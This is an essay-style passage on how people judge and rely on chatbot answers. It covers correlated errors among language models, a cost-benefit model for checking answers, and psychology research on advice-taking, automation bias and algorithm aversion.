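The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found evidence that people believe a statement first and correct it afterwards. His team showed people invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When another team used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's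 co-authors, argues that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns change far fewer minds than people fear, and that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible.

This is fairly good evidence about how people treat other people, but it may not carry over to chatbots. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in human communication comes from speakers' interests, because other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are. A voter who gets a wrong ballot deadline from a chatbot won't find a motive behind the error, which may reassure her.

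### Five methods, tried on a chatbot

Magnus asks in *On trusting chatbots* whether each of five methods that people use to judge claims they find online would work on a chatbot. He wrote in 2023 and 2024, and his own examples come from ChatGPT 3.5.

He first rejects the idea of looking up how reliable chatbots are. He thinks no single percentage would make sense, because accuracy varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the version of the chatbot. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that the press has ridiculed, it may have improved generally, or somebody may have fixed only that answer.

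Later testing largely supports him. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models that had no web access. The models got between 58 and 91 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but when they wrote out their answers, none scored above 0.45 on a scale of factual correctness from 0 to 1. Even within one country's law, the results depended heavily on the format of the question. The two formats still ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.94), so a test score can be a good guide to which model to use even when it is a poor guide to how far to trust that model's answers.

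**Authority.** People believe an established reference work because of the kind of source it is. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have this standing, because it maps only what people say, with no independent connection to the world they are talking about. He imagines a language model trained on transcripts of chess games along with commentary and gossip about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or start an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. He considers a counterexample: researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on Othello moves, while in a chatbot any such representation would be mixed up with everything else people write, including essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*. His argument is a good reason to expect occasional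 strange errors, but it doesn't establish how frequent they are, and a source can be reliable without being an authority, as the parrot that recognises red things is.

Laypeople can check whether someone sounds like an expert. Someone who writes like a physicist has probably picked up some physics in learning how. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this command of a field's language interactional expertise. In people it tends to come with real knowledge, though there are glib exceptions. Language models learn the style directly, so their style is not a sign of knowledge. Goldman's worry about smooth witnesses applies more strongly to chatbots, because coaching a witness takes money and effort, while a chatbot writes smoothly about everything. In the Colombian test, answers that addressed the question better tended to be less correct (a correlation of −0.46).

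**Plausibility of content.** A reader can reject a claim that is too wild to be true. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure label from his own papers, and it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that the last two names don't match. Magnus accepts implausibility as a reason to reject a claim. Believing a claim because it sounds reasonable works with sincere people who say when they are guessing, but he thinks it fails with chatbots because they write guesses and reports in the same way.

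**Spot checks.** If a guidebook is right about the reader's home town, she has some reason to believe it about the next town. (Magnus calls this calibration, in a different sense from the one used so far.) The check works because it would be a coincidence if the guidebook were accurate only about the places she already knew. Magnus found that ChatGPT could be quite good on inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, but hopeless on his obscure thesis, which is closely related. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, the chatbot replied that it had no information. But when he asked about inductive risk first, it then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. A user who first tested the chatbot on a familiar topic would therefore have been more likely to get a false answer.

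**Sampling.** People often believe a claim only after they find it in several places. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. If a reader also checks traditional sources, he doesn't see why she needs the chatbot.

### Systems that search, run code or write checkable proofs

Magnus's description fits many current products less well, because their answers depend on more than the patterns the model learned about which words go together. A chatbot that searches the web draws on pages it retrieves after the user asks. One that runs code takes its result from the program's output, and one that writes a formal proof can submit it to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

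A cited page restores part of Goldman's check on arguments because it can let laypeople verify a claim that otherwise only experts could. An Arizona voter doesn't know election law, but she can read "five calendar days" on the county's website. A page also usually shows who published it, so she can judge the county's credentials and interests instead of having to judge the chatbot. This is an improvement over models that cite from memory. Magnus predicted that they would be bad at citation because it requires looking things up in records. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms their offline models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong norm or didn't exist.

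But a link isn't enough. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that users must be able to tell whether the source supports the particular claim and why the system selected it, and to challenge the answer if it doesn't hold up. Even a reader who does all this can be misled by an old page, such as an article about Arizona's previous rule that supports "five business days". The voter could catch an invented or misread source by opening the link, but to catch an outdated one, they would need to know that the law might have changed.

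Running code also prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct wrong inputs. If someone asks what a loan will cost and the model enters a yearly interest rate as a monthly one, the program will produce the wrong total, and a borrower who can't read code sees only that total. For a person who wants working software, however, running the program provides Goldman's best kind of evidence. The result is exoteric, meaning that she can check it herself, for example by seeing whether a button does what she asked.

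Computer-checked proofs go furthest in letting a novice rely on an argument without trusting its source. Goldman assumed that an argument could directly justify a novice's belief only if the novice could assess its premises and steps. With a proof checker, he can know that the steps are valid without following them, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. He still needs to know that the formal statement being proved means what he thinks it means, and he may need an expert for that. Very few everyday questions can be put in this form; a proof checker can't establish, for example, when a voter's county will stop accepting corrections.

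None of these tools shows users how accurate a chatbot has been on questions like their own, or what interests the company that built it has. They also don't show whether using several chatbots is better than using one.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose three sources each get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right, whichever answer is correct. Someone who thinks yes and no are equally likely asks all three, and they all say yes. If their errors are independent, each yes is four times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no (0.8/0.2). The odds that the answer is yes are therefore 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent.

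Goldman shows why the multiplication can fail. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two sources X and Y who both say that p is true, the formula from the previous section becomes

odds after both = odds before × P(X says p | p true) / P(X says p | p false) × P(Y says p | X says p, p true) / P(Y says p | X says p, p false)

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that the same is true of an imperfect follower. If Y repeats 40 percent of what X says, whether or not it is true, the fraction is still 1. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

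Three models that learned the same mistakes from the same texts are like the guru and two followers. When they agree, the odds that they are right remain 4 to 1, the same as for one model alone. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. A simple way to represent them is to assume that on some share of questions all three models give the same answer, which is right 80 percent of the time, and that on the rest they err independently. That share then equals the correlation between any two models' errors.

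| Correlation of errors | How often all three agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.45 | 74% | 87% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Even at a correlation of 0.25, a unanimous answer is more than five times as likely to be wrong as one from independent sources.

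### How far models share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

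Newer studies report average correlations in the range of the table's middle rows. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 0.46 across a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one, for 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't reveal how often a whole group fails together, so the table is only a rough guide. In a larger pool of 67 models, every one failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as the pairwise figures would suggest. (They didn't necessarily all give the same wrong answer.)

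The most direct test of unanimity comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli marked them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

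When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the sentences are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too. By a rough estimate, though, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes.

Choosing models from different companies is less help than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

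P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation of their errors. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, the share that both accept is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that share only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations within and across model families, respectively, using one method of reading models' internal activity. The share they observed fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that method and rose slightly with another. It would usually be better to choose a second model for its accuracy than for its difference from the first.

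Shared training data probably causes some of this overlap. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of made-up names in computer code, found that 55 percent of invented module names appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25 percent of other inventions, and suggests that gaps in the training data are responsible. By contrast, *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions, found that GPT-5's false answers overlapped least with those of other models, often by less than 35 percent. This may be because a model that makes few errors has few to share. Kim and colleagues avoided that problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong.

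Web search may give chatbots another shared source of error. An Arizona voter could have asked three of the models in the election study and got the same outdated deadline from each.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is also a weak check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a project in which 53 students put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 percent of cases. More consistent answers were still somewhat more likely to be right, both for GPT-4.1 and for the smaller models in the project.

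Magnus was mostly right about sampling, but he underestimated its value as a warning. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that combining models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, because agreement can't reveal the errors they share. Disagreement always reveals an error, since two conflicting answers to a factual question can't both be right. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was correct 91 percent of the time when the models were unanimous and 63 percent when at least one disagreed. Ana lacked this kind of clue, one that differs between right and wrong answers. A voter who gets different deadlines from two chatbots has good reason to call the election office, but their agreement would be a much weaker reason to skip the call.

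## When checking an answer is worth the cost

A voter can confirm a ballot deadline by calling the election office, but the call may mean twenty minutes on hold, and nobody could do that for every answer they get from a chatbot. One way to decide is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Checking pays when

(1 − a) × d × L > c

Here a is the system's accuracy on questions of this kind, so 1 − a is the chance that the answer is wrong. d is the chance that a check would catch an error, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of the check, in the same units as L.

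Suppose that d is 0.8, L is 100 and c is 2. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 on average, four times what it costs. At 99 percent accuracy it saves only 0.8, so the user should skip it. The break-even point is 97.5 percent. (The formula assumes that a check never makes anyone reject a right answer, which a careless check can do.)

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives the same condition for scientists deciding whether to verify a paper, and adds the option of ignoring the paper. If a right answer is worth 10 to the user in the example, she should ignore any system less than about 73 percent accurate, because even checked answers would cost her more than they were worth. She should check answers from systems between 73 and 97.5 percent accurate, and trust answers from more accurate systems.

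### Better systems and unseen errors

The table follows a user who asks 1,000 questions and always makes the choice that the formula recommends.

| Accuracy | Saving per check | Check? | Errors | Errors uncaught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | Yes | 100 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 97% | 2.4 | Yes | 30 | 6 | 2,600 |
| 98% | 1.6 | No | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 0.8 | No | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

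When accuracy rises from 97 to 98 percent, the system makes fewer errors, but more of them get through because the user stops checking. She is still better off, because she saves 2,000 on checks and loses only 1,400 to the additional undetected errors. Her overreliance score rises from 0.2 to 1, so a reasonable decision about time can produce a score that looks like blind faith.

But she has also given up her only way of noticing when the answers get worse. If a new law makes the system's answers on some topic much worse, she'll go on accepting them until one visibly harms her.

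A sensible user would also decide whether to check an answer based on how much an error would cost. With a 99 percent accurate system, checking is worthwhile once an uncaught error would cost more than 250, so she might accept a film time without checking but look up a drug dose.

### Errors that are hard to detect

An error that is hard to see lowers d and raises c. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening time for a museum, a glance at the museum's website will nearly always reveal it. The outdated Arizona deadline is harder to catch, because a quick search may turn up the same old rule. Suppose the chatbot is 90 percent accurate and L is again 100. A search that would catch one in five such errors saves 2, which is no more than it costs. A phone call that would catch 95 percent of them saves 9.5, but it isn't worth making if the wait raises its cost to 10.

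People also have to repeat the work of checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that each new reader who wants to verify a scientific paper's argument has to reconstruct it again.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants still missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so the difference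 overstates how much time checking adds.

People also choose checks that are easy but nearly useless. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some participants who had fact-checking tools accepted a chatbot's answers unchecked, or asked the same chatbot to confirm them. The same check is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent internet access, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a lack of local reference sources among the things that make verification slower and harder.

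### Why users can't easily learn the accuracy

The formula needs a value for a, and a user might hope to get one by checking for a while. Suppose she checks 30 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 10 percent, she would still have about a 4 percent chance of such a clean run (0.9³⁰). The highest error rate p that remains compatible with n clean checks, at 95 percent confidence, is the solution of

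(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. By this rule, 30 clean checks are consistent with an error rate as high as about 10 percent. The user would need 120 clean checks to lower that limit to the break-even rate of 2.5 percent, and 300 to lower it to 1 percent. At 2 each, those 300 checks would cost as much as six uncaught errors.

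This also assumes that she catches every error. If she catches only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With the quick web search that finds one error in five, 30 checks that turn up no errors would be compatible with a chatbot that is wrong about half the time.

But the limit isn't a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use it as a cautious estimate may make worse decisions, and recommends combining the clean record with whatever else they know. Someone who started out thinking every error rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely should expect a rate of about 3 percent after 30 clean checks. A published test of the system's current version on similar questions, if one exists, would be a much better starting point.

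### Whether people respond to these costs

People seem to decide when to check roughly as the formula recommends. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed or the system had done well for a while.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on this question. Earlier studies had mostly found that people accepted wrong suggestions just as often when the AI explained itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task alone. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion,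 and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. This fits the idea that overreliance depends on how much effort checking saves or takes, because a small maze is easy to solve anyway, while in a large one following a highlighted line is far quicker than searching for the exit. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to trace, people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation.

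Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another of their studies, 114 participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them $0.50 rather than $0.01. The last study measured how much people valued an explanation by offering them less pay for mazes that came with one. Out of a possible 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

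These experiments are good evidence that overreliance isn't a fixed habit. But the mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations, because every wrong route visibly broke a rule that everyone understood. When a chatbot explains a false deadline, the explanation usually contains no such visible error. Participants also knew that errors were common, because the AI was wrong in one maze out of five and they had practised with feedback beforehand.

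Later tests give the idea mixed support. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed. With it, people found the agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The display reduced c but did little for d. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance. This result fits the cost account a little awkwardly, because a partial explanation leaves the reader more to work out. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain similar findings by arguing that making people think raises the cost of relying blindly. They may be right, but a theory that can attribute a result to either cost is hard to refute unless somebody measures the two costs separately, as they did in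 their last study.

### Rare errors and reliable machines

So far d has been a fixed number, but it probably falls as errors become rarer. Psychologists have studied this mostly with pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did.

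Professionals do the same. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1 percent of the mammograms the radiologists read in this period showed cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the same 14 radiologists read all 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Rarity wasn't the only difference, since the second session was obviously an experiment. However, one would expect radiologists to try harder with what they took to be real patients.

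Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but don't become reliably worse at telling targets from other things. The shift in how much evidence people demanded was very large (1.8 standard deviations), although smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect for them. Reading a paragraph is also a different task from searching an X-ray.

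High stakes may not fully offset people's tendency to miss rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem for the operators of chemical plants and power stations. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person, and then ask a person to watch the computer. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task" when the computer's decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because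 operators can then judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Chatbot users can read at their own pace, which makes checking easier for them than for people who monitor automatic systems in real time. But users who are told to check important information still have to watch for unlikely errors in answers that usually draw on more knowledge than they have. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but the errors language models make are mostly not obvious.

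Even an obvious failure may not keep people alert for long. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

### What the model leaves out

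In the formula, L counts only the user's own loss. Suppose a voter gets a deadline from a chatbot that is 99 percent accurate and passes it on to four neighbours, who all act on it. Checking would save her an average of 0.8, which is less than the cost of checking, but it would save the five of them a total of 4. If she cares about her neighbours, she'd be right to check, even though the formula implies she shouldn't.

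It also ignores what people learn by checking. Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking them themselves, so they learn less from an assistant they believe is always right than from one they know can be wrong. Trattner has explored this only in simulations, but cites a randomised experiment on high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam, taken without it, than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints largely avoided the problem. If Trattner is right, skipping a check today makes later checks slower and less likely to succeed. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

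The formula also treats each user separately. If 10,000 people each ask a 99 percent accurate system a question and its errors are independent, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer. If they all ask the same question and get the same answer, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are misled, and otherwise none are. The average number misled is the same in both cases, but 100 voters who miss a deadline are unlikely to change an election, while 10,000 might. A single check that reached all 10,000 people would save 8,000 on average, but that is only 0.8 per person, so a check that costs 2 isn't worth it for someone acting alone.

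Widespread reliance on AI can eventually damage the sources people would use to check it. Kuhle imagines a body of research in which careful authors are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, while the others copy their answer from the same AI. When the AI is wrong, most papers are correct only if fewer than 37.5 percent are copies. Above that share, a reader who checks the AI's wrong answer against the majority view will find that they agree.

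## Experiments on advice from people and from algorithms

A user who thinks an answer isn't worth checking still has to decide how much weight to give it. If she thinks a bridge dates from the 1930s and a chatbot gives 1962, she can keep her own guess, adopt the chatbot's date or pick a date in between. Psychologists have studied this decision for decades, at first with human advisers.

### The judge-adviser experiment

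In a judge-adviser experiment, the participant plays the judge. She first answers a question, usually with a number, and often says how confident she is. The experimenter then shows her another answer and says who or what it came from, and she answers again, often with a bonus for accuracy. Researchers compute the weight of advice from her first answer, the advice and her final answer. They can also show the same advice to two randomly chosen groups under different labels, so that a difference in weight between the groups reflects the label and not the quality of the advice.

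People typically move about a third of the way from their own first estimate towards the advice they receive. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own view egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good advice.

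How much this costs depends on the adviser. Suppose that the judge's errors and the adviser's are independent, and that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low. If s is the size of the judge's typical error, t is the adviser's and w is the weight of advice, then

average squared error = (1 − w)² × s² + w² × t²

which is smallest when w = s² / (s² + t²). If the two are equally good, the best weight is 0.5, and it halves the squared error the judge would have had alone. A weight of 0.3 reduces it to 58 percent, so she still gets most of the benefit. But if the adviser's typical error is half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, which leaves only 20 percent of the squared error, while a weight of 0.3 leaves 51 percent. Discounting is therefore a small mistake with an equal and a large one with somebody much better.

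*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people adjusted to how accurate an adviser was but still missed, on average, 13 percent of the accuracy they could have gained. This happened even though they had feedback after every trial and, in one experiment, the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes the same shortfall and adds that it was especially large with the best advisers. People seem to accept that an adviser generally knows more than they do, but too often doubt the adviser in a particular case.

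Researchers have several explanations for why people discount advice. People may stay too close to their first number, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, as *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out. They may also be guarding against advisers who want to mislead them, but that can't be the whole explanation. In an experiment reported in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon and colleagues, 2026), two partners shared their earnings equally, so neither had a motive to deceive the other, and they could discuss what each had found. Their guesses still responded 54 percent less to information the partner had uncovered than to information they had uncovered themselves.

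An average weight can also hide what individuals do. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the average is 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick with this warning. Many questions people ask chatbots also have no halfway answer. A voter can't average five business days with five calendar days and has to choose one.

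### Learning how good an adviser is

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran four studies of how advisers gain and lose a reputation. Three measured the weight people gave to advice, and the fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People quickly formed opinions of advisers, and those opinions changed unevenly, which may make a good reputation easier to lose than to gain. In some cases people adapted to an adviser's quality without being told the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give the example of advisers whose guesses were much less accurate than the participants' own.

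Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people could also detect smaller differences. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which box held more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70 percent of the time. After each judgment, one of four advisers, each a photograph with a recorded voice, gave her opinion, and the volunteer answered again. Two advisers were right 80 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other was no more accurate when she sounded sure than when she sounded unsure. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such feedback.

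Even without the feedback tone, volunteers moved further towards accurate advisers and those whose confidence was informative. Their trust ratings tended in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, though with only 23 people in each group they could easily have missed one.

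The volunteers could learn this because they were fairly good at the task themselves. If a is the judge's accuracy on a question with two possible answers, b is the adviser's, and their errors are independent, then

P(they agree) = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a judge is right 70 percent of the time, she agrees with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time on 62 percent of questions, and with one who is right 60 percent of the time on 54 percent. So a judge can use agreement as a rough substitute for feedback. Disagreement is stronger evidence against the adviser when the judge is sure of her answer than when she is guessing. A model that weighted agreement by the judge's confidence predicted the volunteers' final answers better than one that only counted agreements.

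Using agreement to judge an adviser's accuracy fails when the judge and the adviser make the same mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung programmed the advisers' answers to depend on the participant's first answer. One adviser was right only 60 percent of the time but agreed with the participant 80 percent of the time, largely by repeating the participant's errors. Another was right 80 percent of the time but agreed only 60 percent of the time. Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy affected how far they changed their answers, but agreement affected it more. Even participants who heard the tone after errors put extra trust in advisers who agreed with them. This was a bad policy with the less accurate of these two advisers, who agreed slightly more often when the participant was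 wrong (83 percent) than when the participant was right (79 percent).

In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but they differed in when they agreed. Participants without feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when participants were already sure. Participants with feedback rated her lowest, which was reasonable because she tended to support them when they least needed it.

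### Automation bias

Advice researchers mostly found that people gave too little weight to others' advice, but aviation psychologists worried that pilots relied too much on machines. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the other indicators participants could see were always correct. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring than those with it.

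The people using the computer missed events when it failed to alert them (errors of omission). They also followed its wrong recommendations, even though their training and the other indicators contradicted its advice (errors of commission). Researchers call both automation bias.

The simulator's computer was a simple monitor by today's standards, but the distinction between errors of commission and omission also applies to chatbots. A voter who uses the expired Arizona deadline makes an error of commission. A Utah voter makes an error of omission if she never learns about the four-digit number for the ballot envelope because the answer left it out and she read nothing else. Judge-adviser experiments can't detect omissions, because the adviser always answers the experimenter's exact question. The usual measures of overreliance and underreliance can't detect them either, because they record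 only whether a person accepted the system's answer.

The simulator study also qualifies the finding from the later maze experiments that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they could easily see the error. The simulator's participants made these errors even with correct information in front of them, and such information helps only if people look at it.

### Algorithm aversion

Research on statistical forecasts suggested that people relied on them too little. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that formulas predicted outcomes such as students' grades and parole violations better than experts did. Many experts didn't want to use the formulas. Dietvorst's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, but those that did made fewer errors.

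In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people avoid relying on algorithms. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applications from past students and predicted how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, with the same choice applying to all ten. They earned a dollar for each prediction that was close enough.

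Across five studies with 2,367 participants in total, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's predictions had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In one study, the choice was between the model's predictions and another participant's, so the result wasn't just a preference for one's own work. Dietvorst and colleagues think people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. They suggest that a driver whose own detour turns out to be slow will usually shrug it off, but may stop using a satnav that makes the same error.

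### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-adviser method and found the reverse. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half of them read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and the others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those people's guesses.

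The table gives the average weight of advice in this experiment and three others.

| What people estimated | Participants | Advice labelled human | Advice labelled algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight (university participants) | 154 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

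Someone who started at 143 pounds would have ended at about 149 with the human label and 152 with the algorithm label. The algorithm label made estimates more accurate because the advice was almost exactly right, but people still moved no more than halfway towards it. In the last experiment, some participants also chose their adviser before seeing any advice, and 39 out of 52 picked the algorithm over another participant.

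In the dating experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.12 more weight than the human advice. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict this result, and on average they expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight.

### How both results can be true

The two sets of experiments conflict much less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues never showed their participants an algorithm making mistakes. Some of Dietvorst's participants hadn't seen the model perform either, and Logg and colleagues point out that those people chose the model more often than the human. Both teams therefore found that people without experience of an algorithm tend to favour it. Dietvorst and colleagues also showed that seeing its errors can change this, though it doesn't always. Logg and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s by Jaap Dijkstra in which people still preferred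 a computerised expert system's output after seeing it err.

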